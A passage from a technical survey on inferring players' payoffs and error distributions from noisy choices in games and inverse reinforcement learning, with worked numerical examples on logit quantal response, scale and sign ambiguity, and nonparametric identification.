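Freihaut and Ramponi give an example in which differences between the players have the same effect. Two hunters each choose Stag or Hare. Both receive 3 if they both choose Stag, 1 if they both choose Hare, and 0 if they choose differently. One hunter has a precision of 0.5 and chooses Stag 78% of the time, and the other has a precision of 1 and chooses Stag 89% of the time. Because their partners choose Stag at different rates, an observer who knows both precisions and knows that the hunters have the same payoffs gets two independent equations.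 These imply that Stag is worth 3 more than Hare if the partner chooses Stag, and 1 less if the partner chooses Hare. If the hunters had been equally precise and played alike, the two equations would have been identical.

### A worked example

In the next game only Row's payoffs matter:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 18 | 8 |
| Row plays Bottom | 8 | 16 |

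Row has a precision of λ = 0.1. If Column plays Left with probability q, Top is worth 18q + 8(1 − q) to Row and Bottom is worth 8q + 16(1 − q). Top is therefore worth 18q − 8 more than Bottom, and multiplying this difference by λ gives Row's log odds of playing Top, 1.8q − 0.8.

The observer knows none of this, but sees Row play against three different opponents:

| Column plays Left | Row plays Top | Log odds of Top |
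|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43.5% | −0.26 |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 61.3% | 0.46 |

The log odds rise by 0.72 as q rises by 0.4, so the slope is 1.8. Extending the line back to q = 0 gives −0.8, so the observer recovers −0.8 + 1.8q. Two opponents would have been enough to find this line. The third provides a check, because the three points would not generally lie on a straight line if Row's errors weren't logit or if Row's payoffs or precision had changed during the observations.

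At q = 0 Column always plays Right, so the line's value there, −0.8, is λ times Top's advantage over Bottom against Right. At q = 1 the line reaches 1.0, which is λ times Top's advantage against Left. An observer who knows that λ = 0.1 can correctly conclude that Top is worth 8 less than Bottom against Right and 10 more against Left. The line crosses zero at q = 0.8/1.8 = 0.444, where Row is indifferent.

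The four payoffs themselves remain unknown. Row would play exactly the same way if the payoffs against Left were 118 and 108, or −82 and −92, so the observer can't tell whether Row hopes Column will play Left. This matters to anyone who wants to do Row a favour or predict how much Row would pay to influence Column.

The scale of the payoffs can't be recovered either. Dividing every payoff by ten, to get 1.8 and 0.8 for Top and 0.8 and 1.6 for Bottom, and raising λ to 1 leaves the log odds at −0.8 + 1.8q. Both sets of payoffs would therefore produce the same table, however many opponents Row faced.

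With finite data, even the line is hard to estimate precisely. If the true slope is 1.8, its standard error after 100 rounds against each opponent is about 0.7. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true slope would take about 1,600 rounds against each opponent, far more than people play in most experiments.

### Supplying the scale

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* assumes that the observer knows λ. Virk and colleagues wanted to do without this assumption, which is why they call their method "blind". Their main theorem concerns zero-sum games whose payoffs are weighted sums of d known features. It says that equilibrium play determines both the weights θ and the precision λ if the observer knows the norm of θ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and two further conditions hold:

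- The stacked matrix of equations has rank d.
- At least one player does not choose all actions equally often.

Given the known norm, these two conditions are also necessary.

The proof is short. Write the equations as $X\theta = y/\lambda$, where X is the stacked matrix and y lists the log odds. Because X has rank d, exactly one vector w satisfies $Xw = y$, and this vector must equal λθ. Because play is not uniform, y is not zero, so w isn't either. If the norm of θ is C, the norm of w must be λC. Therefore

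$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert w\rVert}{C}, \qquad \theta = \frac{w}{\lambda}.$$

The condition on uniform play excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, where logit players choose each action a third of the time whatever the stakes and precision.

The same arithmetic works on the previous example, although that game isn't zero-sum. Row's play yields w = (1.0, −0.8), whose norm is about 1.28. The true payoff advantages are 10 and −8, with a norm of about 12.8, and an observer who knows that norm infers that λ is 0.1. An observer who believes the norm is 1.28 infers from the same play that λ is 1 and the advantages are 1.0 and −0.8.

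The data thus determine only the direction of the payoff vector, since its length is assumed. The theorem therefore shows only that an observer who already knows how large the payoffs are can measure someone's rationality by watching them play. Virk and colleagues prove that if the assumed norm is, say, twice the true one, the estimated payoffs and the temperature τ = 1/λ are both twice their true values, while the direction stays correct. Their simulations agree.

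An experimenter could instead find the scale by paying Row a bonus for playing Top and measuring how much the log odds change. If a bonus worth 5 to Row raises them by 0.5, then λ = 0.1 and the other payoffs follow in the same units. This requires changing Row's payoffs, so someone who can only observe play can't do it. It replaces the assumption about the norm with an assumption about what the bonus is worth to Row, which is probably easier to defend when the bonus is money.

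### Does the missing scale matter?

For many purposes, the scale of a person's payoffs doesn't matter. Multiplying them all by a positive number never changes which of two gambles has the higher expected payoff. In the worked example, Top is the better choice when q is above 0.444 and Bottom when it is below, whichever candidate scale is used. A machine choosing between gambles on Row's behalf could therefore use any of them. Virk and colleagues suggest that the relative importance of the features is often enough for modelling behaviour. In standard expected-utility theory, one person's payoffs have no natural unit anyway, so on that view the observer has lost no real information.

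An observer who knows only the product of λ and the payoffs can still predict noisy play in a new game built from the same outcomes, as long as the player's precision doesn't change.

Not knowing the scale of the payoffs becomes a problem when the new game includes a payoff from outside the old one. Suppose a regulator imposes a fine that lowers Row's payoff from Top by 5. At q = 0.5, Row plays Top 52.5% of the time before the fine. If the payoffs are 18, 8, 8 and 16 with λ = 0.1, the fine lowers the log odds by 0.5 and Row plays Top 40% of the time. If the payoffs are a tenth as large and λ = 1, the log odds fall by 5 and Row almost never plays Top. Data from before the fine, however much there is, can't show which forecast is right.

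Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this kind of failure to an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. People's decision rules change when policy changes, so rewards that merely fit the old behaviour may give wrong predictions. Valid predictions in a changed environment require people's actual rewards.

Changing the stakes raises a related difficulty, because people may concentrate harder when more is at risk. If all payoffs double and λ stays the same, the log odds double. If λ also rises, the log odds more than double, and the observer can't tell how much of the increase comes from the payoffs and how much from λ.

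The problem is worst for comparisons between people. Suppose that Ann and Ben both play according to −0.8 + 1.8q. Ann might care ten times as much as Ben about the outcomes and be a tenth as precise, so their play would not help someone decide which of them should get their way. If Ben's line were steeper than Ann's, he might have stronger preferences or only be more precise.

So the missing scale matters little when serving a single person whose situation stays much the same, but it is a serious obstacle to weighing one person's interests against another's. Borrowing λ from earlier experiments is of limited help because the estimates vary widely. In *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) take λ as given because experiments have already measured it, and cite estimates from 4 to 16 for payoffs between 0 and 1. An observer who picked a value from that range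 could be wrong about the size of someone's payoffs by a factor of four.

### Why a player's mistakes are informative

Noise makes a player's payoffs easier to infer, and a flawless player is the hardest to read. In the worked example, the observer can use the noisy player's choices to recover the exact ratio of Top's advantage against Left to its disadvantage against Right, which is 1.25. A perfect maximiser would always play Bottom at q = 0.3 and always play Top at 0.5 and 0.7. The observer would then learn only that the indifference point lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so the ratio could be anything from 1 to 2.3.

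*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies what exact Nash play reveals when the observer assumes nothing else about the payoffs. All the actions a player uses must have the same expected payoff, and no action the player avoids can have a higher one. The observer can't tell how much worse the avoided actions are, and payoffs of zero everywhere always fit.

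These conditions also make the inference fragile. Suppose Column always plays Left and Row always plays Bottom. Then Bottom is worth at least as much to Row as Top, possibly far more. But if Row plays Top once in a million rounds, the two must be worth exactly the same. No finite record can rule out such a rare action, and Barbara and colleagues prove that in the worst case no finite number of observations is enough to estimate the set of possible payoffs. The problem becomes solvable if the observer knows that players use each action either never or with at least some minimum probability. It is also solvable if the equilibrium need only be approximate, though this requires more observations as the permitted departure from equilibrium shrinks.

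The logit observer and the Nash observer interpret a rare action differently only because they make different assumptions about mistakes. If Row plays Top once in a thousand rounds, the Nash observer concludes that Top and Bottom are equally good, while the logit observer concludes that Top is worse by ln(999)/λ, or about 6.9/λ.

Wu and colleagues show how much the information in mistakes can be worth. In a Stackelberg game, a leader first commits to a strategy, and a follower sees the commitment before choosing. Security planners use such games to model patrols and attackers, and the setting has the advantage that the observer needn't guess at the follower's beliefs. In one of their examples, the payoffs (leader's first, then follower's) are as follows, with labels added for readability:

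| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| Leader plays Down | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A perfect follower always plays B, so the leader should play Down and get 1.1. The leader could not learn from this follower's play whether A was slightly worse than B or disastrous. A logit follower with λ = 7.6, one of the estimates Wu and colleagues cite, plays A about 32% of the time. Against this follower, the leader expects to lose about 31 by playing Down and gain about 32 by playing Up. The leader can also use the 32% to work out how close A is to B. The log odds of playing A are −0.76, and dividing by 7.6 gives −0.1, so A is worth 0.1 less to the follower than B.

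In general, Wu and colleagues prove that a leader with m actions can recover the follower's payoffs from the follower's choice probabilities under m linearly independent leader strategies, however many actions the follower has. One constant for each leader action remains unknown, like the level of each column in the worked example. These constants don't affect the follower's choices, so they don't affect the leader's best strategy. Earlier algorithms for perfectly rational followers could need exponentially more observations as the game grew.

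The simplest choice is for the leader to play each action on its own, so that each action reveals one set of payoff gaps directly. In the worked example, we would observe Row at q = 0 and q = 1 instead of extrapolating from 0.3 and 0.7. With 100 rounds at each value, the standard error of Top's advantage against Left would be about 2.3 instead of 3.9.

The benefit of noise has a limit, and a simple case shows where it lies. Suppose one action is worth 1 more than another and the observer sees 1,000 choices:

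| Precision λ | How often the player errs | Standard error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.005% | No usable estimate |

At λ = 0.1 the payoffs barely influence the choices. At λ = 10 the player errs about once in 22,000 choices, so the observer will probably see no errors at all and learn only which action is better. Wu and colleagues prove a general bound that reflects both effects. The number of observations needed rises as the follower's rarest response gets rarer, and the error in the recovered payoffs is inversely proportional to λ.

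All of this relies on the logit curve. An observer can infer a gap of 0.1 from a follower who errs 32% of the time only because the logit formula matches that gap to that error rate. A different error distribution would give a different gap. The observer therefore has to know how mistakes depend on the size of payoffs before using mistakes to infer that size.

### Strategic identifiability

A leader planning patrols doesn't need to know everything about a poacher's payoffs. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, therefore set a weaker goal, which they call strategic identifiability. The leader estimates the follower's reward and plays the strategy that would be best if the estimate were right. The estimate is good enough if the leader earns nearly as much against the real follower as a leader who knew the true reward would.

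The weaker goal tolerates several kinds of ignorance. The leader can get the constants wrong, because they don't affect the follower's behaviour. The scale isn't an obstacle either, provided the follower's precision stays the same, since the leader only has to predict responses. (Bergerault and colleagues assume a known precision.)

Even so, passive observation can fail. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, a leader who sticks to one strategy can't guarantee a loss below a certain positive amount with probability above one half. This holds for any strategy the leader sticks to, even with infinitely many observations.

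The worked example shows why. Suppose Column is the leader, wants Row to play Top, and has always played Left with probability q = 0.5. Column knows that Row's log odds of playing Top are 0.1 at that q, which fits both −0.8 + 1.8q and 1.0 − 1.8q. Column should always play Left if the first line is correct and always play Right if the second is. If Column guesses wrongly, Row plays Top 31% of the time instead of 73%. Column couldn't distinguish the two lines with more rounds at q = 0.5, however many, but could with a modest number at q = 0.6.

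Bergerault and colleagues turn this into a method. After a warm-up phase, the leader repeatedly picks the strategy whose response is expected to be most informative about the follower's weights, observes the response, and updates the estimate. With d weights and K interactions, the leader's expected loss shrinks in proportion to √(d/K), so four times as many interactions halve it. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. But the guarantee requires a warm-up whose length grows exponentially with the product of the follower's precision and the assumed bound on the size of the weights, so very precise followers are again hard to learn from. The method can also run with a shorter warm-up, but then the guarantee doesn't apply.

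This goal is more useful for a leader who wants to anticipate the follower than for someone who wants to help the follower. An estimate could pass the test and still be badly wrong about which of the leader's actions the follower would welcome, because that depends on the constants that don't affect the test.

### How problems with one decision-maker differ

Researchers first proved results like these for single decision-makers, where the gap between equations and unknowns is different. One example is a person who moves between states and chooses an action in each, as a driver does at successive junctions. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards, and the choice frequencies give n(k − 1) independent equations. With ten of each, the observer has 90 equations for 100 unknowns, compared with 18 for 99 in the 10 × 10 zero-sum game. The difference arises because a single decision-maker's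 rewards are not averaged over an opponent's actions.

Cao and colleagues describe exactly what remains unknown. Let π(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s, γ the weight on the future, and T(s′|s,a) the probability of moving to state s′. For an observer who knows λ, the rewards that fit are

$$f(s,a) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The observer can choose v freely, and each choice gives one reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly. In that explanation, v(s) is the total value of being in state s from then on.

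This ambiguity therefore adds unknown terms to the reward, and it remains even when the observer knows λ. The scale ambiguity multiplies the reward and arises because the observer doesn't know λ. Virk and colleagues stress that these are separate mathematical problems and that solving one doesn't help solve the other.

The observer can't separate what someone enjoys now from what they expect to gain later. A driver who always takes the coast road might love the view or might want to reach the bridge at the end of it. Both explanations fit the driver's choices equally well while the bridge is open, but they predict different routes if it closes.

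As in games, it helps to observe behavior under different conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that watching people with the same reward but two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. For example, an impatient driver who still takes the coast road probably likes the view. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) also study inference from several experts with the same reward in different environments, in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The method assumes that the experts want the same things, which is reasonable for copies of one robot but a strong assumption for different people.

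Noise helps identify the reward here too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a known temperature, two rewards that produce the same logit behaviour can differ in only two ways. They can differ by the additive term just described, and they can distribute reward differently among the states an action might lead to, as long as the action's expected reward is unchanged. If the demonstrator is instead an exact maximiser, any change to the reward that preserves the set of best actions is undetectable.

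Games with many steps have all these gaps. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* addresses them by assuming that the long-run value of each pair of actions in each state is a weighted sum of known features, with the same weights in every state at a given step. The observer can then combine the equations from all the states. If enough of them are independent, they determine the long-run values, and subtracting the expected future value gives the immediate reward. The feature assumption thus removes both the additive ambiguity and the ambiguity from averaging over opponents, but the observer must still know λ.

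## Proofs: what can be recovered when the error distribution is unknown

The logit formula turns choice frequencies into payoffs, but an observer rarely has independent evidence for it. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) note in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that even when each person in a group follows the formula, the group's pooled choices usually do not, a result they credit to Russell Golman. Suppose half of a group has a precision of 0.5 and the other half a precision of 4. If one action is worth 1 more than another, the group picks it 80.2% of the time. If it is worth 2 more, the group picks it 86.5% of the time. The log odds are 1.40 and 1.86, so an observer who fitted one logit formula to the pooled choices would think the second payoff gap was only a third larger than the first, when it is actually twice as large.

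If a cautious observer therefore keeps the quantal response model but leaves the error distribution unspecified, the remaining assumptions are far too weak to infer payoffs from a single game.

### Fitting any behaviour in a single game

Haile and colleagues proved that QRE can reproduce any choice frequencies in any game, as long as every action has some chance of being played and the errors are required only to have a mean of zero. The result still holds if the errors must also be independent across actions, or if they must have the same distribution for every action, but it generally fails if both are required.

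The proof for identical distributions uses a circle. Suppose action A is worth 1 less than action B, and we want errors that make the player choose A 90% of the time. We label a circle with the numbers from −7.5 to 7.5, so that the two ends meet. We pick a random point as B's error, then move 1.5 further round to get A's error. Each error is equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle, so both have the same distribution and a mean of zero.

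If B's error is below 6, A's error is 1.5 higher. This more than makes up for A's disadvantage of 1, so the player chooses A. These cases cover 13.5 of the circle's 15 units, or 90%. In the other 10%, the move crosses the join, A's error is 13.5 lower than B's, and the player chooses B. With a shift of δ and a half-width of κ, the probability of A is

$$p_A = 1-\frac{\delta}{2\kappa},$$

provided that the shift is larger than A's disadvantage. Keeping the shift at 1.5 and reducing the half-width to 1.875 gives 60% instead.

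Independent errors can produce the same result. Let B have no error, and let A's error be +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The mean error is again zero, and the player again chooses A 90% of the time.

A logit observer who saw A chosen 90% of the time would conclude that A was worth 2.2/λ more than B. An observer who allows any error distribution can't tell which action is better. A could be worth 100 less than B, for example, if the shift were 101 and the half-width 505. Haile and colleagues point out that this is worse than an ordinary failure of identification, because the choices don't narrow down the payoffs at all.

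Errors like these are hard to believe, but the usual assumption that errors are independent and identically distributed is also questionable. Haile and colleagues suggest that errors may be larger when payoffs are larger, and that similar actions may have similar errors. For example, a driver who overrates one coastal road will probably overrate another.

Haile and colleagues don't take their theorem as a refutation of QRE. They recommend comparing a player's behaviour across several games, assuming that the errors have the same distribution in all of them. This invariance assumption is much more restrictive than it may look. If the circle stays the same and A's disadvantage grows from 1 to 2, the probability of A falls from 90% to zero, because a boost of 1.5 is now smaller than the disadvantage. If A becomes better than B by 10, the probability is still only 90%. A second game would probably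 be enough to reject this error distribution.

When the payoffs are known, invariance makes QRE testable without assuming a shape for the errors. Haile and colleagues prove that if a player's actions are ranked from highest to lowest by the change in their expected payoffs from one game to another, the total probability of the top action, the top two, and so on cannot fall. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) develops a related test that requires probability to move, on balance, towards the actions whose expected payoffs rose more. Friedman and Gonçalves (2025), in *Quantal response equilibrium with a continuum of types*, provide tests for two-action games in which players' private characteristics vary continuously.

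### Regular quantal response equilibrium

In response to an early version of Haile and colleagues' paper, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proposed restricting behaviour directly instead of restricting the errors. They call a quantal response function regular if it meets four conditions:

- **Interiority:** every action has a positive probability.
- **Continuity:** the probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
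- **Responsiveness:** if one action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, its probability rises.
- **Monotonicity:** an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability.

In the pennies game, Column does better with Tails whenever Row plays Heads more than half the time, and Row does better with Heads whenever Column plays Heads more than 20% of the time. Monotonicity therefore holds only if Row plays Heads more than half the time and Column plays Heads between 20% and 50% of the time. This region covers only 15% of all possible pairs of frequencies. Goeree and colleagues find a similar figure, one sixth, for another lopsided version of matching pennies.

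The first 16 rounds of Ochs's experiment fall inside the region, but the last four fall outside it because Row played Heads only 45.5% of the time. Replacing the logit curve with another regular one would not bring them inside, though four rounds is a small sample.

Monotonicity also gives some information about unknown payoffs. In the worked example, Row played Top less than half the time when Column played Left with probability 0.3, and more than half the time when that probability was 0.5, so Row's indifference point lies between the two. By trying more probabilities, the observer could locate this point exactly and, without using the logit formula, recover the ratio of Top's advantage against Left to its disadvantage against Right. But this works only if Row plays each action half the time when indifferent.

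Monotonicity can fail with errors much less contrived than the circle. Goeree and colleagues consider three options worth 1, 2 and 3, with independent, normally distributed errors. If the error on the worst option has a variance of 10 and the other two errors each have a variance of 0.01, the player picks the worst option about a quarter of the time and the middle one almost never. Someone choosing between two familiar restaurants and an unfamiliar one might behave like this. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people violate monotonicity. They also show that it holds whenever the errors are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them among the actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent and identically distributed errors are a special case.

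Exchangeability also rules out some monotone behaviour, and *The paradox of monotone structural QRE* (Velez and Brown, 2019) studies such cases. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 1 and 3, and a player chooses them 3%, 35% and 62% of the time. The player chooses better actions more often, but no exchangeable errors can produce these frequencies.

Any three error values can be assigned to the three actions in six orders. In three of these, the best action's error is higher than the middle action's, so the middle action loses. In a fourth, the worst action has the highest error and the middle action the second highest, so the middle action can win only if the two highest errors differ by less than 1. In a fifth, the middle action has the highest error and the best action the second highest, so the middle action can win only if the two highest errors differ by more than 2. These conditions can't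 both hold, so the middle action wins in at most two of the six orders, and its probability is at most one third.

The argument also works in reverse, giving information about payoffs from a single game. An observer who assumes exchangeable errors of any shape and sees three actions played 3%, 35% and 62% of the time can conclude that the middle action is closer in value to the best one than to the worst. But Velez and Brown see the restriction as a warning that the model may be misspecified. They prove that with three or more actions, no additive-error model that always respects monotonicity can produce every monotone pattern of play. This settled a question Goeree and colleagues had left open, because regular QRE is not restricted in this way.

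Goeree and colleagues also doubt that errors add to payoffs, because a 25-cent error is unlikely when pennies are at stake but common when hundreds of dollars are. They discuss an alternative in which errors multiply payoffs and each action's probability is proportional to a power of its payoff. If the power is 1, a player choosing between payoffs of 2 and 1 picks the better action 67% of the time. Adding 10 to both payoffs reduces this to 52%, but would not change logit choice probabilities. Multiplying both payoffs by 10 changes logit choice probabilities but has no effect under the power rule. The noise model therefore also determines which facts about a person's payoffs show up in their behaviour.

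### Planners and rewards

Regular QRE still assumes that people are more likely to choose what is better for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether behaviour alone could justify even this assumption. They model a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A quantal response function is one kind of planner. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner.

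Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, since the planner could be one that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. They describe three degenerate explanations that always fit:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

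A preference for simpler explanations does not rule out these degenerate ones, even if they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running any explanation's planner on its reward gives a description of the behaviour, and this takes only a short extra program. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each degenerate explanation consists of that description and a few more lines of code, so all three are among the simplest available.

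A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would need to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic explanation is longer, but do not prove it. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic explanation is very short. They therefore restrict the argument to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

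The degenerate explanations seem less of a problem when data are limited. Payoffs that predict a person's choices in new games have an advantage over a list of past choices, which has to grow with every new game. But this advantage disappears in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, where the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Their other result is harder to dismiss. Suppose we reverse both the reward and the planner in a realistic explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. The reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour in every situation and is about as simple as the original.

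In a game, this amounts to changing the signs of both the precision and the payoffs. Since

$$\exp(\lambda\,\bar u_j)=\exp\big((-\lambda)(-\bar u_j)\big),$$

a player with precision λ and payoffs u behaves exactly like one with precision −λ and payoffs −u. In the worked example, Row has a precision of 0.1 and log odds of −0.8 + 1.8q. Someone with a precision of −0.1 who valued the outcomes at −18, −8, −8 and −16 would have the same log odds. This person would like least what Row likes most, and would usually choose the action they liked less.

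Observing more opponents can't distinguish a person's payoffs from their negatives. Knowing the norm of the payoffs doesn't help either, because both have the same norm. Virk and colleagues' theorem recovers the precision only because it assumes λ is positive. A machine that acted on the wrong sign would work against the person it was meant to help. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards. It implies that without some assumption about the planner, any policy a machine follows has a possible reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

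They compare the problem to Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The observer needs what they call normative assumptions about what people want or how people plan, and behaviour alone cannot supply these. People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes, so they presumably share such assumptions already. In a game, a very modest assumption can settle the sign. For example, assuming that Row prefers 18 to 8 rules out the reversed explanation.

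Researchers usually improve their behavioural models by adding information about human behaviour by hand, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead uses no formula for errors. It assumes a declared limit on how much reward each demonstrator gives up by behaving suboptimally, and keeps the rewards under which no demonstrator exceeds their limit.

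In the worked example, when Column plays Left 70% of the time, Top is worth 4.6 more to Row than Bottom, and Row loses an average of 1.78 a round by sometimes choosing Bottom. If the payoffs were reversed, Row would lose an average of 2.82 a round by sometimes choosing Top. With a limit of 2 on this average loss, an observer would accept the true payoffs and reject the reversed ones. But the observer would also accept reversed payoffs of half the size, which imply a loss of only 1.41, so the limit rules out reversed payoffs only if the observer has fixed the scale.

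Each method that recovers something about payoffs, or tests a model of errors, gets past Armstrong and Mindermann's result by assuming something:

| Work | Payoffs | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Virk and colleagues | Weighted sum of known features, with a known norm | Logit, with positive λ |
| Bergerault and colleagues | Weighted sum of known features | Logit, with known λ |
| *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* | All known except one | Logit, with λ taken from earlier experiments |
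| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* | Unknown | Any, within a declared limit on losses |
| *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* | Known | Any shape, but the same in every game |
| Hoelzemann and colleagues | Any increasing function of the player's own money | Any shape, but the same in every game |

The last row is the most surprising, since it leaves both the payoffs and the error distribution largely open.

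### Changing the opponent's payoffs

Hoelzemann and colleagues prove that an experimenter can recover both the error distribution and the payoffs by varying the money in a game. They use a version of matching pennies that has the same form as the worked example. The amounts below are money (Row's first, then Column's), and the experimenter chooses m and n:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
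|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | m, 8 | 8, 16 |
| Row plays Bottom | 8, n | 16, 8 |

Let u(x) be what an amount x is worth to Row. The observer doesn't know this function, but assumes that it increases with x and that Row cares only about Row's own money. Row knows the probability q that Column plays Left, and compares the actions by their expected payoffs plus errors.

Let F(x) be the probability that Row plays Top when Top's expected payoff is x higher than Bottom's. F depends only on the difference between the two errors, and the observer assumes F is continuous and strictly increasing. The errors on the two actions can have different distributions and be correlated. By invariance, F is the same for all m and n.

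If Row plays Top with probability p, applying the inverse of F gives

$$F^{-1}(p) = -\big[u(16)-u(8)\big] + q\,\Big\{\big[u(m)-u(8)\big]+\big[u(16)-u(8)\big]\Big\}.$$

Suppose the experimenter holds m fixed and raises n. Column gains more from Left and plays it more often, so q rises. Row's own money hasn't changed, so the terms in square brackets stay the same and the right side is a straight line in q.

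Equal steps in q therefore produce equal steps in Top's advantage, though the observer doesn't yet know how large those steps are. By recording how often Row plays Top at each q, the observer learns the shape of F but not its location or scale. Knowing $F^{-1}$ at any two probabilities would determine both.

The experimenter can also find the zero point from the data by setting m to 16. The equation then becomes

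$$F^{-1}(p) = (2q-1)\,\big[u(16)-u(8)\big].$$

At q = 0.5 the two actions have equal expected payoffs, whatever the function u is. Taking the gain from 8 to 16 as the unit of payoff makes the right side simply 2q − 1. Suppose the observer then sees the following play:

| Column plays Left | Top's advantage, 2q − 1 | Row plays Top |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 38% |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 54% |
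| 0.6 | 0.2 | 63% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 70% |

The last two columns give the error distribution directly. Row chooses Top 54% of the time even when it offers no advantage. Unlike standard logit QRE, this method can treat this habit as part of the errors.

The next step is to recover the payoff function. Suppose the experimenter raises m to 40, and Row plays Top 63% of the time when q = 0.4. According to the table, 63% corresponds to an advantage of 0.2. The observer can therefore solve

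$$0.4\,\big[u(40)-u(8)\big]-0.6 = 0.2,$$

which gives u(40) − u(8) = 2. Going from 8 to 40 is four times as large a gain in money as going from 8 to 16, but it is worth only twice as much to Row. Repeating this for other values of m traces out the whole function u, up to the usual choice of zero and unit.

The data also provide a check. If u(40) − u(8) = 2, then Top and Bottom are equally good when q is one third, so Row should again play Top 54% of the time. Hoelzemann and colleagues turned this kind of check into a general test of QRE and applied it in a laboratory experiment in Vienna. They also extended the theorem to games with more players and actions, where the experimenter has to vary the money attached to at least two outcomes for each player.

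The theorem identifies F only over the range of probabilities that Row's play covers. In the example, the observer learns nothing about errors large enough to push Row above 70% or below 38%. Outside the laboratory, the observer would also have to find something that changes Column's payoffs without affecting Row's. If Row is wrong about how often Column plays Left, q is the wrong scale for Row's errors.

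### Why an opponent helps

The corresponding result for a single person choosing without uncertainty is negative. Without restrictions on payoffs, we can't learn anything about the error distribution from the person's choices. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite a 2013 theorem by Andriy Norets and Satoru Takahashi for this result.

Suppose an observer watches a shopper decide whether to buy a coffee at various prices. Each new price gives the observer one new frequency but also one new unknown, how much the shopper values having a coffee at that price. For any error distribution, the observer can choose values that fit the frequencies exactly. In the game, a change in Column's play adds a frequency but no unknown, because it only changes the weights on Row's existing payoffs.

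The opponent's role here is to provide a gamble with varying odds. The method would work equally well with a single person choosing between lotteries with stated probabilities, and the observer wouldn't need to assume anything about that person's beliefs about another player. Either way, the method requires people to weigh payoffs by their probabilities, as in expected-utility theory. If Row treated a 10% chance as 20%, equal steps in q would no longer produce equal steps in Top's advantage.

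### How much depends on invariance

Invariance lets the observer apply the errors measured at m = 16 to choices made at m = 40. It fails if higher stakes change how carefully people choose.

The observer can detect some violations of invariance. Suppose Row concentrates harder when the prize is 40, so that any advantage affects Row's play as much as one twice as large did before. At q = 0.4 the true advantage is 0.2, but Row plays Top 70% of the time instead of 63%. An observer who relied on invariance would read this as an advantage of 0.4 and conclude that u(40) − u(8) is 2.5. But when q is one third, the actions are still equally good and Row still plays Top 54% of the time, which implies that the difference is 2. The two estimates disagree, so the observer knows something is wrong.

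But if the error distribution can change arbitrarily with m, the payoffs cannot be recovered. The play observed at m = 40 would fit any value of the larger prize, because the observer could always choose an error distribution to match. Hoelzemann and colleagues show that QRE remains testable if a player's errors may depend on the player's own money but not on the opponent's, provided the experimenter varies the opponent's money for at least two outcomes. This weaker assumption is easier to believe, but it is enough only for testing the model. Comparing the values of different prizes requires the error distribution to stay the same when the prizes change.

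I think that makes invariance the most important assumption in the theorem.

### Mistakes and hidden tastes

Even if every assumption holds and the observer recovers F exactly, they still can't tell whether F describes mistakes or hidden tastes, because the equations are the same for both. In Goeree and colleagues' examples, someone asked which of two lights is brighter may misperceive them, whereas the random term in an economic choice may reflect differences in envy, altruism or attitudes to risk.

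An assistant choosing on the player's behalf would need to know which it is. Suppose a logit player has a precision of 1 and chooses between two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The player picks the better action 73.1% of the time. If the other choices are mistakes, the player's average payoff is 0.731, and an assistant who always picked the better action would raise it to 1, a gain of 0.269.

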